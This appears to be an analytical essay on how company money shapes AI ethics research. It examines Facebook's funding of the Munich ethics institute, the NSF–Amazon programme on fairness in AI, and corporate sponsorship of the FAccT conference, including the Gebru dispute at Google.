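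The evidence is limited because Osgyan asked about press reports without confirming them, and the approval clause is known from accounts of a leaked document. Still, the reports are specific, and they describe terms that a university would not normally attach to a gift. Columbia's gift rules would forbid such a veto over staff, and Harvard allows one only under a sponsored research agreement. Neither policy bound TUM, but comparison with them shows that the Munich letter set some of the controls of a contract on money labeled as a gift.

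Whether the public assurances were false depends on the assurance. None of the terms Osgyan listed set a research topic or let Facebook read or block a paper. Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new...*, had warned experts who take technology companies' money about "getting gagged", but the reported terms don't support that fear. Lütge may also have been right that he could choose his research freely, though this depends on how narrowly the letter defined the permitted use of the money. The claim that Facebook had made no stipulations at all is much harder to defend, because a veto over the next director is a stipulation, and the director has the most say over what the institute studies.

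The second leaked document may matter as much as the first. Osgyan asked whether it obliged TUM to work exclusively with Facebook on augmented and virtual reality, and whether the government saw a connection between the two agreements. She named the donor as Facebook Technologies, LLC, the subsidiary that made Facebook's virtual reality headsets. Her questions don't establish that the agreements were connected, but if they were, a quarrel over an ethics paper could have led Facebook to stop working with TUM's engineers as well as to stop funding the institute.

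### How a right to stop paying could affect choices

Facebook could have influenced the institute without ever withholding an instalment, if the director and the researchers expected that it might.

Suppose Facebook pays the institute $1.5 million a year for five years, though the real schedule may have been different. The institute spends the first payment on doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, whose work takes several years. Their later salaries depend on the remaining $6 million.

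Because Facebook needs no reason to stop its funding, the director has to guess which projects might annoy the company. If the letter had listed permitted grounds for stopping, such as misuse of funds, he could check a project against the list and go ahead.

Suppose the director has two equally good proposals and can afford to fund one. The first is about how self-driving cars should distribute risk between passengers and pedestrians. The second is about whether Facebook's news feed promotes false stories. If he thinks the second adds a 5% chance of losing the remaining $6 million, its expected cost to the institute is $300,000. To be chosen, it must then be better than the first by that amount. The director may see this as ordinary prudence, since his colleagues' jobs are at stake.

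Researchers can make the same calculation before they apply. Someone who wants to study the news feed may decide to apply elsewhere. The director then has no proposal to reject, Facebook pays every instalment, and both sides can truthfully report that the company never interfered.

On these assumptions, the pressure is greatest at the start. After the fourth instalment only $1.5 million remains, so the same 5% risk means an expected loss of $75,000. But by then the institute has hired its staff and chosen its main subjects. The hope of a second grant could also maintain the pressure after most of the first has arrived.

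This argument is weak because the 5% could easily be too high. Facebook was paying partly for goodwill, and it would have lost much of it by cutting off an ethics institute after an unwelcome study. A confident director might even have concluded that a critical paper made the money safer, because Facebook could not then stop paying without looking vindictive. The leak strengthened this protection, since journalists now knew about the clause. The protection would have been weaker if Facebook had quietly stopped paying during a round of budget cuts, which the right to withhold money without explanation made easy.

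The clause on the director mattered only if Lütge left or the university wanted to replace him. TUM could not then have appointed a more critical successor without Facebook's consent, but the clause gave the company no power to dismiss Lütge or instruct him. Facebook also knew his approach to business ethics before it committed the money, so industrial selection could have occurred before the first payment.

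### Lütge's replies

Lütge told Times Higher Education that there were "clear statements" on paper that the institute was "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, and that he would not have taken part otherwise (*Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*, 2019). No Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board, and the institute was looking for other backers.

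He also argued that the money would pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, not new permanent professorships, so the university would have no lasting salaries to cover when the grant ended. That would reduce its need for a second grant and the temptation to avoid offending Facebook.

This is a reasonable answer to worries about what happens after year five, but it does much less to address the years before. Lütge held an endowed chair that predated the gift, so his own post was safe, but a doctoral student halfway through a thesis could have lost their salary if the next instalment had not come. Temporary staff also have the most to lose by antagonising a large employer in their field.

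The advisory board also offered only partial protection. Facebook's announcement said its members would come from academia, civil society and industry. Such a board can support a director who wants to take on an awkward subject, but no public description gave it control over the payments. A second funder would have helped more, because if half the salaries had come from elsewhere, the institute could have survived the loss of Facebook's money.

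Lütge also thought the gift obliged Facebook to act on what the institute found. However, neither the announcement nor the reported terms of the letter gave him a way to enforce this.

### The debate about ethics washing

Much of the German criticism accused Facebook of ethics washing, which means paying for ethics work to look responsible or to hold off regulation. That charge can be true even if the company never interferes and the research is honest. An independent institute is more useful for this purpose than one the company controls, because people are more likely to trust it.

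Facebook had strong reasons to want a better reputation. In April 2018 it had acknowledged to the US Congress that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had gained access to data on up to 87 million users. In their motion, Arnold and colleagues attributed what they called a positive image campaign to Facebook's falling share price and declining user numbers. Köver (2019), in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, judged the gift successful marketing. News outlets across Germany had reported Facebook's commitment to ethics, and she considered €6.6 million a fairly low price for that coverage. Kreiss accused the university of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing department.

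Other academics were more cautious:

- Virginia Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, urged universities to be "very aware" of ethics washing, but stressed that she did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it. She had worked with Lütge on guidelines for responsible AI.
- Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Paris, thought it "quite legitimate and positive" for industry to pay for research on ethics, provided that nobody treated the payment as "absolution" for a company's own responsibilities.
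- Alexander Filipović, a professor of media ethics at the Munich School of Philosophy, was concerned about the arrangement but said that he trusted the university.

Dignum, Chatila and Filipović gave these opinions in January or February 2019, months before the letter leaked. Filipović's trust in particular depended on assurances that the reported terms later made less convincing.

The harshest academic critic was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he said that companies cultivated ethical debates to postpone laws, and that TUM had done "great damage to its reputation" by taking the money. "Nobody believes that this is a sincere initiative by Facebook," he said. Metzinger had seen industry's influence firsthand as one of 52 experts who drew up the European Union's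 ethics guidelines for AI. He thought that industry had dominated the guidelines and that they lacked substance, but he also called them "the best thing we have on the planet right now".

Lütge accepted that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to avoid regulation, but argued that Facebook had shown it was willing to accept government oversight. His main reply was that results matter more than motives. If the institute made algorithms fairer or safer, he saw nothing unethical in Facebook also gaining a better reputation.

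Lütge and Metzinger disagree about whether the research does more good than Facebook's improved reputation does harm, and neither measured either effect. Metzinger's criticism holds if the appearance of action delays rules that would have protected far more people than any paper could. Stronger guarantees of academic freedom would not settle the disagreement, because they would improve the research but also make the publicity more valuable.

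Facebook used the institute as the critics expected. *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU*, a Facebook post about how Europe should balance regulation with innovation, lists the Munich partnership among the company's contributions to trustworthy AI. This is good evidence that the gift had some value in a policy debate, but not that it delayed any law. Companies also routinely mention their donations when they talk to governments.

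Several critics wanted public money to replace the gift. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued in Nature that society should pay for independent research "rather than hoping that industry funding will fill the gap" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). He listed the Munich gift among recent signs that industry was trying to shape the science, morality and laws of AI. Magnus Rattray, who directed the University of Manchester's Data Science Institute, preferred that technology companies pay tax and governments fund such centres. He then had to defend industry money at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, with which he was involved, and conceded that a national AI institute could hardly avoid working with companies that hold so much data.

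The German federal government had set aside €500 million to strengthen its AI strategy in 2019 and the following years, and it already funded the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies digital society. Facebook's gift came to about €1.3 million a year, so the state could have afforded an institute of this size. The case for accepting the gift is therefore weaker than it would be if the only alternative were no institute. Still, Facebook had made an actual offer, while a public grant was only a possibility. The federal government did not know whether TUM had applied for federal money or could have received it.

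### What the institute planned to study

The announced subjects were broad. Research Professional News listed health, policymaking, business and the web economy, along with transparency, accountability and human rights. When the institute opened, Computable mentioned the ethics of self-driving vehicles and legal questions about AI. Lütge's list of core questions included what happens when people leave traces of data on the internet or receive information chosen by algorithms. Those last two questions describe Facebook's business fairly well, so the published plans included subjects relevant to the company.

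Lütge's broad list does not show which subjects received funding, however. A general study of consent to data collection would fit his description without causing Facebook any trouble. It would be a much better sign of independence if the money had paid for a study that tested Facebook's news feed or advertising system for harm.

The institute's press coverage was varied from the beginning. IEAI's *Press Resources & Downloads* includes items from Porsche's newsroom and a magazine published by the lighting company Osram, as well as an April 2020 event on AI in healthcare. Industries other than Facebook's were evidently interested in the work, but press coverage is a poor guide to a research budget because it depends on who asks for an interview.

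The institute also outlasted the original grant. The five years from its opening ended in October 2024, and the Catholic Academy in Bavaria's *Prof Dr Christoph Lütge* still listed Lütge as director for a conference in May 2025. The institute may have had new backers, university money or further help from Facebook, so its survival doesn't show that it had become financially independent. With Lütge still in charge, Facebook had apparently never needed to approve a successor.

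## The US National Science Foundation and Amazon's joint programme on fairness in AI

In March 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon announced that they would each provide about $10 million over three years for university research on fairness in AI. Unlike Facebook and the Technical University of Munich, they published their rules, and Amazon did not help choose the winning projects. The programme is therefore a good test of how far excluding a company from project selection limits its influence on a research agenda.

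The idea for the programme came out of a conversation between the NSF and Amazon, according to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*. Amazon was therefore involved before the call for proposals.

### Three rounds of awards

In its first call, NSF (2019) asked for projects of up to three years costing between $750,000 and $1.25 million, and expected to fund six to nine of them. For the last round, NSF (2021) lowered the range to between $600,000 and $1 million and expected to make ten to twelve awards, with the budget unchanged at $7.6 million. NSF made more awards than it had planned in both of these rounds. It funded 10 projects in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 13 in 2022, or 34 in total.

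The programme was small by the NSF's standards. The agency's share came to about $3.3 million a year, while Congress approved $868 million for its AI spending in 2021, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*. The $868 million includes a lot of work that merely uses AI in other sciences.

Amazon's contribution is harder to determine. The 2022 awards were worth up to $9.5 million, but the amounts listed in Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon, announces latest Fairness in...* add up to only $6.3 million, and ten of the 13 are below the call's $600,000 minimum. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the agency's award database shows only the NSF's share, and the Amazon Science list probably does too. If so, the NSF paid for about two-thirds of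 the final round and Amazon for at most a third.

### What Amazon could do before and after selection

The NSF ran the peer review. Amazon could not take part in or observe the review, or see any proposals. Amazon received only the number of proposals, the number of submitting organisations, and how many proposals fell into each rating category.

Amazon's role grew after the NSF picked the winners. The NSF gave Amazon the lead researchers' names, email addresses and institutions, along with the amount each institution had requested from the NSF. Applicants had submitted a single budget without knowing which funder would pay for what. The two funders told the winners how they would split the cost and asked for revised budgets. Each winner received an NSF grant and signed a separate contract or gift agreement with Amazon.

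VentureBeat reported that Amazon could also negotiate terms before signing. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 call explicitly gives Amazon that right, but the calls don't include the text of Amazon's agreement or explain what would happen if a researcher refused to sign it.

The calls did set several conditions for the winners:

- **Reports.** Amazon could require progress reports in its own format, phone calls, meetings and site visits. The NSF could attend the calls and meetings but did not have to, and it kept its own project reports from Amazon. Researchers were to tell Amazon nothing confidential.
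- **Advice.** Amazon's researchers could advise a project or take on its students as interns, but only if the project's leaders asked or agreed. Nobody had to follow the advice.
- **Ownership.** Researchers could patent their inventions, but they had to give both funders a free, worldwide licence to use them. They also had to publish their results promptly, apart from delays to file patents.
- **Software.** Researchers had to release their code under a permissive licence such as BSD or Apache, which lets a company build the code into a closed product. The rules generally excluded licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms.

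Project leaders also had to attend two meetings a year, one in Washington and one in Seattle. NSF spokesman Robert Margetta said Amazon would host the Seattle meeting, according to Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*.

These terms gave Amazon plenty of contact with the researchers but little power over them. A team that annoyed Amazon also had less to lose than the Munich institute did. Suppose the NSF paid $393,000, a common figure in the 2022 list, towards a $600,000 project. If Amazon withdrew, the team would lose about a third of its money but keep the NSF grant. Researchers might still have preferred to stay on good terms with Amazon if they hoped for one of its research awards or an internship there for a student.

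### How the terms changed

The NSF tightened several rules between the first and last calls. In 2019 Amazon could give researchers software prototypes, computing and support related to its internal research. By 2021 it could only refer them to publicly available software and other support. In the first call, the NSF told researchers not to give Amazon anything they did not plan to share "widely with other parties", and it later changed the phrase to "publicly". Amazon's staff were originally available "as advisors", but the NSF later wrote only that they might "consult".

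The first call also did not restrict who could lead a project. By 2021, people who worked or consulted for Amazon could take part only if their main job was elsewhere and they acted solely in that role. Amazon's reporting rights, its licence to inventions and its exclusion from the review did not change.

The 2021 call lists the new budget range as the only significant change from 2020. The NSF may therefore have made most of the other changes in 2020, after critics attacked the first version. It did not say it was responding to them, but some of the changes closely match their complaints. Nicholas Weber, who studied research funding at the University of Washington, had objected in 2019 that winners might get access to Amazon's technology and internal research.

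### The dispute in 2019

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, accused Amazon of "coopting" the NSF's research on bias. In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, she pointed out that the company sold face recognition to the police, had contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency and treated "workers like robots". She also wrongly claimed that Amazon would review applications.

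Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, was already controversial. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had found that it was worse than IBM's and Microsoft's products at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. The American Civil Liberties Union had used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon disputed Raji and Buolamwini's methods and said they had not tested the latest version. Buolamwini replied that outsiders needed to test the service because Amazon's claims to be free of bias rested on its own internal tests.

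Amazon's conduct elsewhere does not show that it would interfere with the research. A company with a biased product has good reason to fund research on bias, and Weber agreed that Amazon was "doing the right thing" by trying to understand a problem it had made worse. But Whittaker's objection was partly about reputation. Amazon's logo appeared on a federal call for proposals, and Weber asked why a company that earned billions from AI should get its logo there for a "paltry" sum.

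Weber's other objection is harder to answer. A researcher who planned to test Rekognition might refuse Amazon's money to avoid a conflict of interest. Under the joint programme, that researcher also had to give up the federal money, even though the programme suited their subject unusually well. The firewall could not prevent this, because the researcher would drop out before the review began.

Weber thought Amazon should simply have given its money to the NSF. Sarah Roberts, at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house. Yochai Benkler, who had also criticised the Munich gift, wanted governments to make companies share their data with publicly funded researchers through protected databases, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019). His proposal would have given researchers access to data that the joint programme's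 grants did not guarantee, because the programme did not require Amazon to open its systems to anyone.

The NSF replied to Benkler that it controlled the selection, that results had to be open and that Amazon's advice was voluntary. It added that partnerships with companies give university researchers real problems to work on and help their results reach the market. Margetta said the NSF had also checked that the programme gave Amazon no competitive advantage.

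Other defenders were mainly pleased that someone was funding the research. Bill Howe, a colleague of Weber's, called the programme "really quite huge" and said it was the first to focus expressly on fairness in AI. Miriam Vogel, who ran the non-profit EqualAI, also welcomed it. The White House was then proposing to cut the NSF's $8.1 billion budget by more than $1 billion, so a larger programme funded entirely by the government looked unlikely.

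### The Brookings assessment

Brookings, a Washington research institute, reviewed the programme in 2021 and found "no reason to believe the NSF's independence has been compromised". None of the grant recipients it contacted had concerns about the selection, and NSF officials confirmed that working with Amazon was optional. Brookings concluded that corporate funding of truly independent research was unobjectionable, especially compared with companies funding academics directly.

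Brookings also considered what Amazon stood to gain. The call for proposals said the research should help to produce AI systems that people "readily accepted", and large technology companies would benefit greatly from more public trust in AI. But Brookings thought a company might pay more attention to research it had helped to fund. It cited a fairness measure that Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford and her co-authors had promoted. Amazon then added the measure to its cloud service, where thousands of customers could use it.

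The verdict on selection seems right, because the published rules support it and nobody has produced evidence that the NSF broke them. The interviews are weaker evidence, since grant winners have little reason to complain about how the NSF chose them. People who decided not to apply would have been better sources on Weber's point. The Wachter example shows that Amazon uses outside research on fairness, but not that it needed the joint programme to do so. Brookings disclosed that the NSF and Amazon were among its donors.

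### What the programme funded

The table sorts the 24 projects from the second and third rounds by main purpose, using the lists in NSF (2021) and NSF (2022) and the longer summaries from Amazon Science.

| Main purpose | 2021 | 2022 | Total | Examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Technical methods for general use | 7 | 7 | 14 | Reducing bias in computer vision; speech recognition that works for people with strong accents or disabilities |
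| Applications in a particular field | 4 | 4 | 8 | Hiring; care of critically ill patients; online advertising and pricing |
| Social, legal or economic study | 0 | 2 | 2 | What fairness should mean in refugee resettlement; how people understand risk scores in juvenile justice |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 24 | |

Some projects could go in a different row. One from 2021 developed ways for large numbers of users to pool their experiences of an online system to detect discrimination that none of them could see alone. It counts here as a technical method, but it also concerns how people can hold a company to account. Moving a few projects would not change the overall pattern, since even the two in the third row included a substantial amount of computing.

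The first round seems to have been similar. Wright (2020), in *Amazon–National Science Foundation Collaboration on Fairness in AI*, grouped the round's ten projects into four areas: fairness in algorithms, accountability and transparency, using AI to promote equity, and making AI's benefits available to everyone. One team studied why some ethnic groups have more complications after heart surgery. Another worked on measures of fairness for predictions of whether offenders will commit further crimes.

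The technical projects took on difficult questions. One team asked people which kind of fairness they wanted from an algorithm that advises judges on bail. Suppose the algorithm is equally accurate for two racial groups, with 20 mistakes per 100 defendants in each. In each group, 50 people would commit no crime if released. The algorithm wrongly recommends jail for 15 of those 50 in the first group (30%) but only five in the second (10%). Respondents slightly preferred an algorithm that made this kind of error equally often in both groups to one that was equally accurate overall. COMPAS, a well-known risk score, was about equally accurate across racial groups but wrongly labelled more Black defendants as dangerous.

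None of the 24 descriptions mentions an Amazon product, but several projects were related to Amazon's business. In the 2022 round, one team used face recognition to test its methods, one worked on speech recognition, one on machine translation, one on predicting online purchases, and one on discrimination in advertising and pricing. In the 2021 round, Carnegie Mellon researchers studied the variations in speech that confuse smart speakers, according to CMKL University's *CMU Researchers Win NSF-Amazon Fairness in AI Awards* (2021). Amazon makes the Echo, one of the best-known smart speakers.

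This may or may not be a sign of influence. Amazon had an obvious use for better speech recognition, but so did its competitors and anyone whose accent existing systems could not handle. Some of the work could have caused Amazon trouble. The speech recognition team planned tests that outsiders could run on a system without seeing its code, and anyone could use such a test on Amazon's voice assistant. The descriptions are also too short to rule out that the resulting papers tested an Amazon product.

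The firewall probably widened the range of topics. At least four of the 24 projects dealt with courts, child welfare, refugees or other public services. Brookings considered fairness in government a subject that companies might leave out entirely if they funded the research alone.

### What the call invited and what it left out

The NSF and Amazon invited work on transparency, explanations, accountability, ways to detect and reduce bias, and the mathematical limits of fairness, and said they welcomed other topics too. By 2021 they had added participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help plan it, and acknowledged that computer scientists could not choose the right measure of fairness by themselves.

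However, the other requirements considerably limited which projects could qualify. Every project had to show "computational innovation" and explain how it would put its results into real systems. In 2019 the NSF expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science, and by 2021 it required this, so a law professor without that expertise could join a team but not lead one.

The programme might receive two proposals about face recognition. The first is for an algorithm that makes equally few mistakes with Black and white faces. It is computational, a police force could adopt it, and a researcher could measure its success. The second is for a study of whether the police should use face recognition at all. Reviewers could be completely fair to both applicants and still have to reject the second, because the study might find that the police should not use it, which would leave no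 innovation to put into a real system.

Whittaker (2019), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, told a committee of Congress that summer why the second kind of question matters. She did not discuss the NSF programme, but she argued that perfectly accurate face recognition would still raise questions about who may watch whom. Her best example was an algorithm that the US immigration agency used to decide whether to detain people or release them on bond. Its operators had adjusted it several times to make it less harsh, but in 2017 the agency changed it so that it never recommended release. That year the agency detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, over three times as many as the year before. A better measure of bias would not have helped people the agency had already decided to detain.

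The call also had no topic on the power of large technology companies, the treatment of warehouse workers or the regulation of AI, all subjects in which Amazon had an interest. The phrase about systems that people "readily accepted" implies that wider use of AI is the goal and lack of trust is the obstacle. Work by a researcher who thinks the public is right to distrust a system does not fit easily with that goal.

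Amazon may not have been responsible for the omissions. The NSF's computing directorate ran the programme with its social science directorate, and a computing agency would probably ask for computing research whoever its partner was. The NSF also had other ways to fund some of the missing work. It directed proposals on differential privacy, a mathematical technique for protecting personal data, to its cybersecurity programme, and from 2018 it had funded 21 exploratory grants on AI and society. The evidence shows that the call favoured questions acceptable to Amazon, but without a similar call written by the NSF alone for comparison, it doesn't show that Amazon was the reason.

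### After the programme

The 2021 call was the last, and the NSF has since archived the programme's page. Todd Leen, one of its directors, told Brookings that the agency was "not walking away" from the subject and would fund it through its general computer science budget. Brookings warned that fairness would then have no budget line of its own and that the NSF would no longer report on the projects together. It recommended setting aside $5–10 million a year.

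That warning became relevant in April 2025, when the NSF began to cancel grants that it considered out of line with the new administration's priorities, including grants on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Research on fairness in AI was at risk because it often deals with race and gender.

Most of the joint projects had probably finished by then. The awards lasted up to three years, so without extensions the first round would have ended by 2023 and the second by 2024. The 13 projects from 2022 were at greater risk of cancellation. The most likely target was a University of Connecticut project on false and biased health information that harms minority groups, because it combined two of the subjects the NSF was cutting. That makes its cancellation plausible but does not show that it happened. Amazon's separate agreements could in principle have continued without the NSF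 grants.

The change probably did more damage to research that had not yet started. In its 2021 call, the NSF had encouraged applications from institutions that serve under-represented groups. In 2025, a researcher had good reason to remove such language from a proposal, or to study the reliability of AI systems instead of their fairness. The White House's budget request for 2026 gave researchers another reason, because it left fairness out of its focus areas. Since the NSF no longer had a separate fairness programme, outsiders would find it hard to measure how much of this work disappeared.

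Weber's alternative, that Amazon simply give its money to the NSF, now looks less safe. It would have freed researchers from the company's reports, meetings and logo, but in 2025 the programme would have depended entirely on an agency that was cancelling grants because of their subject.

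## Company money behind AI ethics conferences, panels and advisory councils

Most AI ethics researchers meet one another, and often their future employers, at conferences. The main one is FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces it to a series of workshops that began in 2014. FAccT's sponsors cannot choose papers, but their employees can submit papers, review them and help to run the conference. Amazon could not choose projects in the NSF programme either, and its staff also took no part in the NSF's review.

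### FAccT's sponsors and budget

Large technology companies have sponsored FAccT since its first year as a separate conference, 2018. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked up the sponsors of its first three meetings and counted 14 companies as Big Tech: ten from the United States (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Uber), Alibaba and Huawei from China, Samsung from South Korea and Element AI from Canada. The first two rows of the table cover only large technology companies, and the last two give full lists.

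| Year | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Google (all three years), Microsoft (two), Facebook (two) |
| 2021 | DeepMind; FAccT suspended Google |
| 2022 | Amazon, DeepMind, Sony AI and the foundation Luminate ($75,000 each); Sloan Foundation ($20,000); LG, MacArthur Foundation, Naver and Twitter ($10,000 each); Microsoft ($5,000) |
| 2025 | Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony, TikTok, Schmidt Sciences, Trustworthy Data Science & Security |

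Companies gave $260,000 to the FAccT conference in 2022, or 71% of its sponsorship, according to Barocas and Hildebrandt's *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023), which the conference's executive committee commissioned. *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025), from the Association for Computing Machinery, the computing society behind the conference, lists nine sponsors for 2025, seven of them companies. The only foundation, Schmidt Sciences, spends the fortune of Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade.

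FAccT depends on this money more than the conferences that Thomas Dietterich had helped to organise, where registration fees covered the core costs. FAccT's fees brought in only $187,000 in 2022. The venue, streaming, online platform, event management and a fee to ACM cost $336,500. (Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs at $386,500, but the items they name reach that total only with the $50,000 for invited speakers.)

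FAccT could have met in 2022 without company money, because it had $105,000 from foundations and a one-off ACM gift of $223,000. After core costs, it would have had $178,500 left for catering, speakers, travel grants and scholarships. It actually spent $450,000 on these, of which the largest part was $190,000 in travel and accessibility grants. Refusing company money would therefore have mostly hurt students and people from poorer countries, unless the organisers had found another donor or charged everyone else more.

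### What sponsors get in return

A company that sponsors the FAccT conference at the top rate of $75,000 gets thanks in the opening and closing sessions, its logo at the venue and on the website, and free registration for eight people, according to FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*. Sponsors that pay at least $30,000 also get the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. All the money goes into a general fund, so a company can't choose which speakers or workshops it funds. No level of sponsorship includes a place in the programme, and FAccT does not support sponsors' recruitment or promotional events.

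Other conferences sell more to sponsors. ACL (2026), which runs the leading conferences on language technology, offers sponsors of its European meeting access, starting at $6,000, to attendees who are looking for jobs. It also lets companies sponsor its best paper awards. EAAMO, a conference on fair access to algorithms and markets, uses its *become a sponsor* page to invite companies to "identify or propose topics" that will shape new technologies. Under its rules, the organisers set the programme without any input from sponsors. The invitation may only mean that sponsors can talk to people at the event, but it suggests that the organisers think companies want influence over topics.

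Sponsorship buys visibility and help with recruiting, since both are on the price list. Recruiting isn't necessarily bad for the field. One commenter on the Princeton CITP analysis pointed out that most computer science PhD graduates don't get academic jobs, so students benefit from meeting employers. Barocas and Hildebrandt still worried that well-resourced companies would have an advantage, and proposed giving universities, governments and charities a contact list too.

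It is harder to show that sponsorship earns a company goodwill. A company can buy public thanks, but the audience may think less of the conference rather than more of the company. At FAccT's 2025 town hall, an attendee who criticised the conference's relationship with corporate funding got a standing ovation.

### Google's advisory council

Google had already failed to win outside approval before the dispute in which it lost its place among FAccT's sponsors. In March 2019 it announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. Abdalla and Abdalla describe the council as a response to concern among employees and the public about Google's work for the US military.

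One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon, declined his seat. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, just over a week after announcing it and before it had met.

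Google had chosen every member of the council and had not promised them the power to block a product. The council might still have given useful advice, and including a conservative was defensible for a company whose products serve people of all political views. But the members had no independent standing from which to defend the council, and Google could end it as easily as it had created it. By refusing to join, Acquisti gave up little more than a seat on a body that soon ceased to exist. His refusal and the employees' petition helped end the council but did not give outsiders any more say over Google's projects.

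### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. She was well known at the FAccT conference, where she and Joy Buolamwini had published a 2018 study of bias in commercial face analysis systems.

In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It warned of their energy use, biased training data and ability to produce fluent text without understanding it. Google was using such models in its search engine. After the team submitted the paper to FAccT, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees.

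Both sides agree that Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. They disagree about nearly everything after that:

- Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the team had submitted the paper for internal approval only a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. In his account, Gebru threatened to resign if Google did not meet her conditions, and Google accepted her resignation.
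- Gebru said that she had not resigned. She had offered to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and Google dismissed her in December 2020 while she was away. She considered the order to withdraw the paper censorship.

Colleagues supported her on the review process, saying that Google often approved papers at very short notice. Abdalla and Abdalla report that leaked documents also showed Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

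Dean's complaint about missing references might have been fair, but it was a weak reason to withdraw the paper, because authors can normally add references during peer review. FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, and the conference published it in March 2021. Google had sponsored the conference in each of its first three years, so the paper's publication is unusually good evidence that sponsorship didn't give the company a veto.

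In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

### What the refusals cost and changed

FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in early March 2021. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a committee member, called the decision "in the best interests of the community" while FAccT revised its policy. The conference still accepted money from DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google, according to Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*.

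The next year FAccT's steering committee voted on potential sponsors and rejected Google and Meta. At the top sponsorship rate, the two companies would have paid a total of $150,000, about four-fifths of what the conference spent on travel and accessibility grants, but the organisers could not be sure that either would have paid that rate.

The suspension led to a new sponsorship policy and contributed to the debate that produced the 2023 review. Google DeepMind and Meta both sponsored the 2025 conference, so the suspension did not keep either company away for long. Google had merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in 2023, so FAccT could no longer treat the two as separate organisations.

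Individual researchers also refused Google's money. In March 2021 Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award to protest the treatment of Gebru and Mitchell. The award was large for a researcher at his stage, though negligible for Google. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who had co-founded the network Black in AI with Gebru, refused Google funding too. In May 2021 Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, groups that support under-represented researchers, said they would stop accepting Google's sponsorship. Their members depended on such money for travel and events, so the groups probably gave up more relative to their means than FAccT did.

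These refusals drew attention to the dispute, but Google did not reinstate Gebru or Mitchell. They may also have unintentionally shifted Google's funding towards researchers more comfortable with the company, because its strongest critics were the most willing to refuse the money and Google could offer it to someone else. If enough critics refuse, this happens even when a company's selection process is perfectly fair. Nicholas Weber had made a similar point about researchers who might avoid the NSF programme because of Amazon.

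Refusing company money did not keep Stark from a senior role at FAccT, which lists him as one of the four programme chairs of its 2026 conference, alongside Michael Madaio of Google. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 to work without Big Tech's influence, mainly with money from foundations. Her departure from Google therefore led to a new place to do the research, which the refusals could not create. But the institute needed other donors, and few researchers are well enough known to attract them.

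### The argument within FAccT

Barocas and Hildebrandt identified six risks from sponsorship: a distorted research agenda, compromised results, undeserved legitimacy for the sponsor, people choosing not to attend, an advantage in recruiting, and vulnerability to a sponsor's demands. They said all six apply to foundations as well as companies.

Their best argument for taking company money was that it works like a tax on the businesses that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. They would have preferred a real tax and public research funding, but few countries offered enough of either. They also doubted that foundation money would be free of industry ties, because many foundations spend fortunes made in the same industry and invest their endowments in the same companies. Foundation grants to an academic conference may also leave less money for civil rights groups.

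Unlike a taxpayer, a corporate sponsor can stop paying when it dislikes how its money is used. Abdalla and Abdalla give the example of Imperial Tobacco, which had regularly paid for a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty. It stopped after law students there helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

The review made 22 recommendations, including that no sponsor should provide more than 20% of the sponsorship money, a limit that each of the four largest sponsors in 2022 had slightly exceeded. It also recommended that registration fees cover the essential costs, so that the conference could go ahead if every sponsor left, and that committee members not vote on a company that employs or funds them, or on its direct competitors.

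The last proposal addressed a real problem, since 18 of the 72 people on the steering committee, which votes on disputed sponsors, had ties to companies that often sponsored the conference. Seven of the 18 were at Microsoft. Solon Barocas worked at Microsoft Research and disclosed a conflict of interest in the review.
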